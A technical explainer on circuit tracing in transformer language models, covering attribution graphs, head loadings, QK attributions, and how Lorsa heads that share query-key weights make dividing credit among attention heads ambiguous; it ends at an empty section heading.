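# Shared query-key circuits and misattribution when tracing circuits through attention heads

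## How attention heads work and how circuit tracing follows them

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. The researcher follows the influence of one internal quantity on the next, layer by layer, to the predicted word. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers use a neural network's weights and activations to try to work out the algorithm it has learned. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which only attention heads carry information from one word to another. Any path from an early word to a later prediction must therefore pass through attention heads, usually several, and the researcher must estimate how much each one contributed. These estimates become doubtful when several heads use the same weights to determine where they attend.

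### The residual stream and its features

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains an attention layer, whose heads run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on one token position at a time. Both take a linear projection of the current vector as input and add their result back onto it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128.

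A single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, and every weight matrix with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers look instead for features: directions in the model's activations that stand for something recognisable and are active on few inputs. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. On a given input it expresses the residual stream at one position as

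$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant bias and $e$ is the error, the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it imitates a computation instead of describing what a vector contains. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the feature activations as $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and the predicted output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, where $h$ is the MLP's input and $f$ is an activation function. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders are useful for circuit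 tracing because they bridge the nonlinearity of the neurons, so the connection between two features can be computed directly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

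### One attention head, step by step

At each position $i$, an attention head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It also multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to $i$ by a second matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The attention score $s_{ij}$, which can be any real number, is the dot product of the query and key divided by the square root of their dimension.

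The softmax then converts the scores from position $i$ into weights that are positive and add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(s_{ij'})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. If three positions receive the scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second position loses more than half of its weight even though its own score hasn't changed. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the weights. Each weight therefore depends on how its score compares with the other scores from the same query.

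In the last step, the head multiplies each earlier vector by a third matrix to get a value, $W_V x_j$. It averages these values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Other heads in the same layer do the same with their own matrices, and their outputs add up.

Elhage and colleagues rearranged these steps so that the four matrices appear in two pairs. With the constant scaling factor absorbed into the weights, as in the rest of the formulas here, the score is

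$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The first matrix is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and what it writes. Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps, and only the two products affect what the head does.

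The separation between the QK and OV circuits has visible effects in small models. In a transformer with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit relates "in" and "at" to the earlier word "keep", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head relates "in" to "mind". The head scales everything its OV circuit writes from a position by the same attention weight.

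Position complicates the QK circuit. Kamath and colleagues, whose work comes up below, point out that the commonly used rotary position encoding changes the linear maps from one position to the next. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) describes the mechanism: the model rotates the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, within several two-dimensional subspaces, by angles that depend on their positions. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score becomes

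$$s_{mn} = (R_m W_Q x_m)^\top (R_n W_K x_n) = x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{n-m} W_K\, x_n$$

because undoing one rotation and applying another leaves only the difference between them. The absolute positions cancel and the distance remains. In such a model a head has one QK matrix for each distance, all built from the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the same pair of features can raise the score when the tokens are neighbours and lower it when they are far apart.

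### Attribution graphs and frozen attention patterns

An attribution graph is the usual product of circuit tracing. It describes one prompt and one output. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues its nodes are the token embeddings, the active transcoder features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

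$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear connection between the two on this prompt. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that determines whether and how strongly it fires.

That sum holds only if the connection is linear, and attention is not linear. The score multiplies two residual stream vectors together, and the softmax applies an exponential and a division to the result. Doubling a source feature could double its contribution through a head, or it could shift the head's attention elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment that avoids this problem, in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the recorded patterns instead of newly computed ones. In the second run, $A_{ij}$ is a constant, the head's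 output $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ is a linear function of the residual stream, and an attention-only model as a whole becomes linear in its tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns in this way, along with the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer. They also add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the substitute model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on the prompt under study. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same technique to image-generating diffusion models and notes that an attention block becomes an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) when its attention probabilities are held fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes both images and text. Hanna and Ameisen, who traced circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion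 parameters, state that the resulting direct effects are exact, conditional on the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph shows what a head moved from one position to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from features on the earlier token "Sally" to the output "Sally". This edge is correct but explains very little, because it doesn't show why the model went back to "Sally" rather than another word. In simpler models, the known reason is that an induction head, a head that looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next, found the earlier "Aunt". That step takes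 place in the QK circuit, where the graph has no edges.

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the missing step is harder to guess. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model picked that option out of three. The omission can also make an input look unimportant. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns. They chose their published case studies to avoid prompts where attention is central, and they report that the graphs were "essentially useless" on many other prompts.

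Better transcoders do not solve this problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoder designs by a replacement score, the fraction of the influence from input tokens to output that passes through no error nodes, averaged over 100 prompts. The score measures how much of that influence a researcher can inspect feature by feature. Because the edges represent only linear effects, a graph could score perfectly without showing why any head attended where it did.

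### Why paths through several layers multiply

Freezing also hides which heads carried an edge. Ameisen and colleagues write the connection strength $w_{s \to t}$ as a sum over every path from the source to the target that doesn't pass through another feature. At each layer in between, a path either stays in the residual stream, which contributes a factor of one, or passes through a head $h$, which contributes that head's attention weight times its OV matrix.

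The number of possible paths between two features grows quickly with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can cross each layer in 13 ways, so there are 13 routes between features one layer apart, 169 between features two layers apart, and more than 4.8 million between features six layers apart. These counts ignore the token positions a path goes through. A path that uses two heads to get from token 3 to token 20 can go through any of the 18 positions from 3 to 20 between the first head and the second, and each choice makes a separate path. Elhage and colleagues had already described similar growth in "virtual attention heads". Two heads in sequence act like a single head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the two originals. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples grows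 with the cube.

Dividing credit between heads is also difficult in principle, and more computing power would not help. A path through two heads contributes a product of two attention weights and two OV matrices. If either head were absent, the whole product would vanish, so there is no natural way to split it between them. How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head terms together from their two-layer model and found only a small effect on performance, though they expected such terms to matter more in larger models.

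In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) avoid long paths by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence. An influence that spans six layers then appears in the graph as a chain of six edges, with interpretable features where the edges meet. They tried three ways of doing this. One was to replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, whose features are carried by combinations of heads within that layer. Another was to train SAEs on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the graph. The third, which they adopted, was to train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers.

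They chose it because the other two let errors build up in the residual stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions. However, the graph loses the transcoder's main advantage, because an edge that passes through an MLP now depends on a gradient at this particular input and may not hold on a slightly different prompt. Attention edges don't have this problem, given the frozen attention patterns.

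### Head loadings

With chains of heads out of the way, Kamath and colleagues can split the attention-mediated part of an edge exactly. Let the source feature have activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and the target feature activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer. The source adds $a_s v_s$ to the residual stream at its position. Head $h$ applies its value matrix $V_h$ and output matrix $O_h$ to this vector, scales it by the attention weight from $p_t$ back to $p_s$, and writes it at $p_t$. The dot product with $v_t$ measures how much of what arrives points in the target's direction. Summed over the heads of the layer, the attention part of the edge is

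$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left( v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s \right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

and each term of the sum is the head loading of head $h$ on that edge. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and, where source and target share a position, from the residual connection.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors trade off. Suppose a "Sally" feature has activation 4 and a "say Sally" feature has activation 2, so that $a_s a_t = 8$, and three heads connect them.

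| Head | OV factor $v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s$ | Attention weight | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Third | −0.25 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The second head attends to "Sally" most strongly, but its loading is less than a third of the first head's because it copies little information that affects the target feature. The third head reduces the edge's weight. Attention weights alone would have ranked the heads wrongly, and so would the OV factors alone if the first head had attended elsewhere.

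Unlike the edge weight in a transcoder graph, the formula multiplies by the target's activation, which is the same for every head and so doesn't change the heads' relative shares. It also uses the target's decoder vector, the direction along which the SAE rebuilds the feature, while a transcoder graph uses the encoder vector that detects it. Kamath and colleagues use the SAE's encoder only to read off activations, so the edges into an SAE feature do not have to add up to its activation, whereas the edges into a transcoder feature do.

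Researchers measured influence through a single chosen head before the method had a name. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a formula from Dunefsky's work to calculate how much an earlier token contributes, through one head, to a transcoder feature. Kamath and colleagues added a way to track such contributions across all heads and all edges of a graph, which they could do because every edge now crosses at most one attention layer.

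### QK attributions

A head loading contains the attention weight as a finished number. To explain that number, Kamath and colleagues go back to the score and use the fact that it is bilinear, meaning linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. If an SAE has decomposed both vectors into features, bias and error, one can put the two sums into the formula for the score and multiply out. With $a_i$ for activations at the query position, $a'_j$ for activations at the key position, and $e$ and $e'$ for the two errors, this gives

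$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i a_i\, v_i^\top W_{QK} b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} v_j + b^\top W_{QK} b + (\text{terms with } e \text{ or } e').$$

The list of these terms is the QK attribution of the score. Each term pairs one query-side item with one key-side item, and the terms add up exactly to the score.

Suppose the query is the second "Aunt" in the earlier prompt and the key is "Sally", again with invented numbers. An "Aunt" feature has activation 2 on the query side, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has activation 3 on the key side. If their directions give 0.5 through $W_{QK}$, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A generic "first name" feature on the key side contributes 0.4 with the "Aunt" feature and 0.6 with the query-side bias, and the error terms subtract 0.3. The score is 3.7, and most of it comes from one recognisable match.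 The bias contribution reflects the head's general tendency to attend to names, whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found a contribution of this kind in the heads they examined on a similar prompt.

With a hundred active features at each position, plus bias and error, a single score from one head has 102 × 102 terms, just over ten thousand. The number of terms grows quadratically with the number of active features, and Ameisen and colleagues named this as the drawback of the approach before anyone in their group had built it into the graphs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest first, which works when a few pairs dominate.

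Real models require two adjustments. If there is a normalisation step between the residual stream and the head, the feature directions must first pass through a linear version of that step. With rotary encoding, $W_{QK}$ must be the matrix for the distance between the query and key positions, and part of the score then reflects position, which no feature in the residual stream represents. Kamath and colleagues developed the method for plain attention and expect it to carry over to the common variants.

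A more serious limitation comes from the softmax. A QK attribution decomposes the score at one position, but the head loading depends on the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at all the other positions. If another word in the prompt also scored 3.7, the head would give it as much attention as "Sally", and the attribution for "Sally" would not show this. A term can also be large without affecting the weights. In plain attention without a normalisation step, pairing a query-side feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score at every key position, so it cancels in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including the negative terms that keep attention away from a word, but they have no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter.

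Head loadings identify the heads that carried an edge, and QK attributions explain each head's attention scores. A head's OV circuit enters only the loading, while its QK circuit enters both measures because it sets the attention weight used in the loading and supplies all the weights used in the attribution. This is not a problem if each head has its own QK circuit. But in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for attention layers in which groups of learned heads share query and key weights, and they were unsure whether such heads can be understood independently. If several heads share a QK circuit, how much can a head loading or a QK attribution establish about any one of them?

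## What it means for heads to share a query-key circuit

Two attention heads in the same layer share a QK circuit if they use the same query weights and the same key weights. Both read the same residual stream, so they compute the same attention scores and have the same attention pattern on every input. A set of such heads is a QK-sharing group. Its members can differ only in their OV circuits, so they attend to the same positions but can copy different information from them.

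Two heads that share a query-key circuit must have the same product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, but their query and key weights can differ, because doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every score unchanged. With rotary position encoding, the product depends on the distance between tokens, so it must match at every distance. The heads must also be in the same layer, because heads in different layers read different residual stream vectors and could attend to different positions even with identical weights.

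### Heads that look alike without sharing

Two heads can have the same attention pattern on one prompt for different reasons. In the text "Harry Potter opened the door. Then Harry", an induction head attends from the last word to "Potter" because "Potter" followed the earlier "Harry". A head that attends to surnames regardless of the current word also attends to "Potter". If "Ron Weasley" appears earlier in the text, the surname head divides its attention between the two surnames, while the induction head still attends to "Potter".

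Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found highly similar attention patterns in most layers of various language models, although they also reported obstacles to sharing attention weights across layers. They observed this similarity on a particular set of texts, so it doesn't establish that any two heads have the same QK circuit.

Heads can also read the same subspaces of the residual stream but match them differently, and so attend to different words. Suppose two heads read only two perpendicular unit vectors, $u$ for singular words and $v$ for plural words. The first head matches like with like, so its QK circuit is $uu^\top + vv^\top$, and the second matches opposites, so its QK circuit is $uv^\top + vu^\top$. If the query vector is $2u$ and the vectors at two earlier positions are $u$ and $v$, the first head gives those positions scores of 2 and 0, which become attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12.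 The second head gives them attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

These two heads could also belong to one group in grouped-query attention, a design that is easy to confuse with QK sharing. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store takes up a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces the store by giving several heads one common set of key and value weights. Multi-query attention goes further and gives all heads in a layer the same set. According to *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026), these designs are now standard in large models such as PaLM and LLaMA. But each head keeps its own query weights, so head $h$ in a group has the QK circuit

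$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K$$

with a common $W_K$ and a separate $W_Q^h$. In the example, both heads can take their keys from $u$ and $v$ in the same order, and the head that matches opposites swaps the two directions in its query weights. Grouped-query attention therefore leaves every head with a pattern of its own, and what its heads have in common is the vectors they compare against and the values they copy from.

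### Only the sum of the OV matrices matters

Exact sharing has a consequence that the looser kinds of similarity do not have. Head outputs add up, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) write out in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, so if two heads have the same pattern $A$ and the OV matrices $W_{OV}^1$ and $W_{OV}^2$, their joint output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}^1 x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}^2 x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \left( W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2 \right) x_j .$$

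The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the two matrices, so adding any matrix $D$ to $W_{OV}^1$ and subtracting it from $W_{OV}^2$ leaves the layer's output unchanged on every input. The rest of the model receives the same vectors, so no test of the model's behaviour could distinguish the two versions of the weights.

Real heads have a limited dimension, which restricts $D$ but leaves a great deal of freedom. Let each head have dimension 64. Stacking the two value matrices gives a matrix with 128 rows, and placing the two output matrices side by side gives one with 128 columns. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $M$,

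$$W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{pmatrix} M^{-1} M \begin{pmatrix} W_V^1 \\ W_V^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Splitting the products back into halves gives two new heads of dimension 64 with the same joint output. Different choices of $M$ can divide that output between the heads differently.

In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the activations of the source and target features multiplied to 8. Suppose two heads share a pattern that gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6, and their OV factors are 0.5 and 0.1. Their head loadings are then 2.4 and 0.48, which add up to 2.88. Moving 0.7 from the first OV factor to the second changes the factors to −0.2 and 0.8 and the loadings to −0.96 and 3.84, but the total is still 2.88. A researcher would credit the first head with most of the edge in the original version, but conclude from the altered version that it works against the edge.

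Each head in a trained model has a definite loading that can be computed from the weights. But the loading depends on how the model stores its computation, and it could be different in another model that computes exactly the same function. Unless some further constraint rules out the alternatives, how to divide credit within a QK-sharing group is a matter of convention.

This freedom disappears gradually as the patterns of two heads move apart. If the heads have patterns $A^1$ and $A^2$, shifting $D$ from one to the other changes the output by

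$$\sum_j \left( A^1_{ij} - A^2_{ij} \right) D\, x_j .$$

The change is zero on every input only if the heads' attention patterns always agree, except for shifts that don't affect the vectors the model actually produces. If the heads put weights of 0.60 and 0.58 on "Sally" instead of both putting 0.6, the same shift would change the joint loading by about 4 percent. Heads with nearly equal patterns are therefore almost as ambiguous. Heads whose patterns agree on one prompt are fully ambiguous on that prompt, but other prompts can distinguish them.

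*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes a related freedom in how heads divide work in trained transformers without shared weights. The models predicted sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, so the correct computation was known in advance. The task fixed only the total contribution that the heads routed to each factor. Sometimes heads specialised in one factor, and sometimes several heads handled one factor together or a single head handled several. The arrangement depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

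### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

QK sharing became a practical problem for circuit tracing with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a replacement for attention layers that He and colleagues published in April 2025. They designed it to address attention superposition, in which a model is hypothesised to spread a single attention behaviour over several heads and pack several behaviours into one head. A Lorsa layer replaces the few large heads of an attention layer with thousands of small ones and uses only a few of them at each token. The hope is that each small head carries out one recognisable behaviour.

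A Lorsa head has an ordinary QK circuit and attention pattern $A^h$, but its OV circuit has only one dimension. The head reads each earlier position along a single direction $w_v^h$, which gives one number per position, and averages these numbers with its attention weights:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \left( w_v^h \cdot x_j \right).$$

The result $z_i^h$ is the head's activation at position $i$, and the separate terms of the sum make up its z pattern. At each position, the layer keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations and sets the others to zero (the top-K rule). Each remaining head adds $z_i^h w_o^h$ to the output, where $w_o^h$ is the single direction it writes in. He and colleagues rescale the weights to give $w_o^h$ length one, so that the activation measures how much the head writes.

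They train the layer to reproduce the output of the original attention layer from the same input. The objective is the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x \left\| \text{Lorsa}(x) - \text{Attention}(x) \right\|^2 .$$

This objective contains no term for the attention patterns. A Lorsa layer that produced the right output by attending to different positions than the original heads would receive the same loss as one that copied their patterns. An explanation of where a Lorsa head attends therefore describes the replacement layer, and applying it to the original model requires separate evidence.

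The choice of one dimension follows from the assumption that a feature is a direction. If so, a head that reads one direction and writes one direction should handle one feature, or a few at most. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic also described a layer of many simple heads trained on the outputs of the original layer. They pushed both the QK and OV circuits towards low dimension. He et al. would have preferred to make both circuits one-dimensional too, but they reduced only the OV circuit.

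Without the top-K rule, one could apply any invertible matrix to mix the OV circuits of heads that share a QK circuit, and the output would stay the same. The rule prevents this because mixing changes the heads' activations, and therefore which heads are kept. The division of work among heads in a trained Lorsa layer is therefore not arbitrary. But the original layer has no top-K rule, so whether the division reflects something in the original model depends on whether that model's attention behaviours are sparse in the way the rule assumes.

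### Why Lorsa heads share their QK circuits

Sharing keeps the number of parameters manageable. Let $D$ be the width of the residual stream and $d$ the dimension of the queries and keys. The read and write directions of one Lorsa head take $2D$ parameters, and a set of query and key weights takes $2Dd$. If $G$ heads share one set, the cost per head is

$$2D + \frac{2Dd}{G}.$$

He et al. set $G = d$, which brings the number of parameters to $4D$ per head. A head with its own one-dimensional queries and keys would have the same number.

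They trained Lorsa layers for every layer of two open models: Pythia-160M, a small research model with 160 million parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. They used 800 million training tokens for each model. The group sizes and exact head counts in the table follow from the numbers of QK circuits they used and the choice $G = d$.

| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
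|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads in each QK-sharing group | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |

Pythia-160M has a width of 768, so 6,144 heads with four times the width in parameters per head need about 19 million parameters per layer, eight times as many as the original attention layer. The ratio is the same for Llama. If every head had its own query and key weights of the full dimension, the number of parameters per head would be 130 times the width in Pythia and 258 times in Llama. One Lorsa layer would then have about 613 million parameters for Pythia, nearly four times as many as the whole model, and almost 35 billion for Llama.

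One way to give every head its own QK circuit without adding parameters is to shrink the dimension of the queries and keys. He et al. tested this on Pythia-160M with contexts of 256 and 1,024 tokens, holding the total number of parameters constant. Performance fell sharply when the dimension went below 64, the dimension of the original heads. They take this as a sign that attention behaviours may need several dimensions to determine where to attend, even if their output needs only one.

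Induction shows why this is plausible. With one-dimensional queries and keys, the score is the product of one number from the query position and one from the key position. The head can rank earlier positions in only one order or its reverse, depending on the sign of the query number. But an induction head has to attend most to the position after "Harry" when the current word is "Harry", and to the position after "Aunt" when it is "Aunt". This requires a separate match for each word, which a single number on each side can't provide.

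He and colleagues also varied the number of separate QK circuits. Moderate sharing did not hurt performance, but performance dropped considerably once a Lorsa layer had fewer QK circuits than the original layer had heads. One would expect this drop if the original heads have distinct patterns that the replacement must reproduce. The researchers adopted both limits as hard design constraints.

The same rules apply to models with other forms of attention. For models with rotary position encoding, the Lorsa layer applies the same rotations to its queries and keys. For models with grouped-query attention, He and colleagues did not group the Lorsa layer's keys and values, and they report no loss of performance.

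### What the groups contain

A QK-sharing group in Pythia has one attention pattern and 64 one-dimensional OV circuits. The sum of these circuits can have rank 64, the same as the OV circuit of one original head. He and colleagues therefore describe a group as almost identical to an original head, apart from the sparsity constraint on each OV dimension. The Pythia replacement is like a layer with 96 ordinary heads instead of 12, in which only a few dimensions of any head are active at a time.

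They still count the members as separate heads because the members often have related but distinct functions. In other groups, they found no clear connection in meaning between the members. These groups are harder to reconcile with the idea that a shared pattern serves one purpose, since the same attention weights must then carry several kinds of information at once.

Two of the arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B probably share a QK circuit. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in layer 16 move information about the number 36 to the last position. Head 20791 responds to first numbers between 27 and 43, head 20931 to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and head 20947 to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from the group that developed the method, states that consecutive heads share a QK circuit. If the numbering in the original experiments follows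 this rule, heads 20931 and 20947 belong to the same group of 128, and head 20791 belongs to the previous group. Heads 20931 and 20947 would then attend to the first number with the same weights and differ only in which digits they read from it.

Heads with related functions tend to be useful on the same inputs, so several heads in a group may be active together even though a Llama group, with 128 active heads spread over 256 QK circuits, has on average only half an active head at each token. The number of heads in a group that matter in practice is also smaller than the nominal 64 or 128, because He and colleagues found that most of their Lorsa heads were inactive. Wang and colleagues link this inactivity to the geometry of attention outputs, which have an effective dimension of only about 60 percent of the available space, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs. They reduced the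 number of dead units in both Lorsa layers and SAEs by starting the training in the directions that the outputs use.

To test whether the 96 or 256 learned QK circuits simply repeat those of the original heads, He and colleagues compared three ways of setting up the learned circuits. They measured the share of the variance in the attention output that the replacement failed to reproduce.

| Query and key weights in Lorsa | Unexplained variance |
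|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and held fixed | 12.4% |

Fixed copies did worse than trained circuits, and He and colleagues infer that training finds information that the original query and key weights do not contain. But the difference is small, and the fixed copies already account for about 88 percent of the variance. Part of the difference may also arise because copying 12 original heads into a larger set of QK circuits provides at most 12 distinct patterns, while training can make all of them different.

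### The 2026 version and later use

He and colleagues presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Its abstract adds a new type of head, the subtoken induction head, which works on characters instead of whole tokens. If a text contains the token "Marion" and later breaks the name off after "M", such a head helps to predict "arion". The abstract also gives more prominence to two parts of the 2025 appendices, the comparison with original heads and an attempt to replace every component of a small transformer with sparse parts.

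The architecture appears to be unchanged in the conference version. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives the same sizes, the same one-dimensional OV circuits and the same default of one QK circuit for every $d$ heads. The discussion of limitations is more specific. According to the summary, He and colleagues now name a risk of misattribution among heads that share a QK circuit. They also list the uniform dimension of the QK circuits as a limitation, since singular values suggest that different attention behaviours need different numbers of dimensions.

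In the current code, users can choose any number of QK circuits that is at least the number of original heads. OpenMOSS suggests starting with the number of original heads multiplied by the ratio of the Lorsa layer's size to the residual stream's. For the two models in the table above, this rule gives the same groups of 64 and 128 heads. But the example configuration for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba, has only 16 QK circuits for 65,536 Lorsa heads, or 4,096 heads per group. Each head's share of the query and key weights is then only 128 weights, a sixteenth of the model's width of 2,048. Such a group no longer resembles one original head, because its OV circuits together can have any rank up to the model's full width. OpenMOSS also strongly recommends initializing from the original attention weights, although this made almost no difference in the 2025 comparison.

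Circuit tracing now uses Lorsa heads directly. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists an April 2026 OpenMOSS release with about 16,000 heads per layer, of which 64 are active at a time. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, these heads appear as nodes in an attribution graph alongside transcoder features. Each node has a list of the query-side and key-side features that contribute most to its attention. For two heads in the same group, these lists are computed from the same query-key weights.

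### Measuring overlap between original heads

Original heads are not designed to share QK circuits, but they may come close to doing so. One way to measure how close they come is to compare the subspaces that their weights span, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) do in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. In a head with dimension 64, the query, key, value and output weights each span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

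The projection kernel compares two such subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on until all $m$ dimensions have a partner. The kernel is the sum

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i = \text{tr}(P P')$$

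where $P$ and $P'$ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by members of one set of perpendicular directions, the kernel simply counts the directions they have in common. In GPT2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a width of 768 and heads of dimension 64, two random subspaces would have an expected overlap of 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3 out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues use a distribution for random subspaces as the reference point.

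Their measure ignores the size of the weights. The Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues divides the norm of the product of two weight matrices by the norms of the matrices themselves, which gives extra influence to a few dominant directions. Across head pairs in GPT2-small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among the pairs that either measure places in its top 3 percent, the correlations lie between −0.25 and 0.19. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the pairs that a researcher would pick out as closely related.

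Yamagiwa and colleagues examined heads with known functions to see which measure is more useful. Earlier research had identified the heads that GPT2-small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Many of the pairs with the highest projection kernel connect these heads. For example, the output of a head that discourages attention to the repeated name overlaps strongly with the query weights of later heads that copy the other name. The output of heads that attend to the previous token overlaps with the key weights of induction heads. The pairs with the highest Composition Score more often involve heads with no known role in the task.

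These comparisons measure communication between layers by pairing the output weights of one head with the query, key or value weights of a later one. To find near-sharing within a layer, one would compare two heads' query weights with each other and their key weights with each other, which the definition of the kernel allows. Exact sharing requires the maximum value of 64 in both comparisons, but reaching it is not sufficient, because the singular and plural heads from the earlier example would also reach the maximum in both while attending to different words.

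## Why an activation trace mixes query, key and value effects

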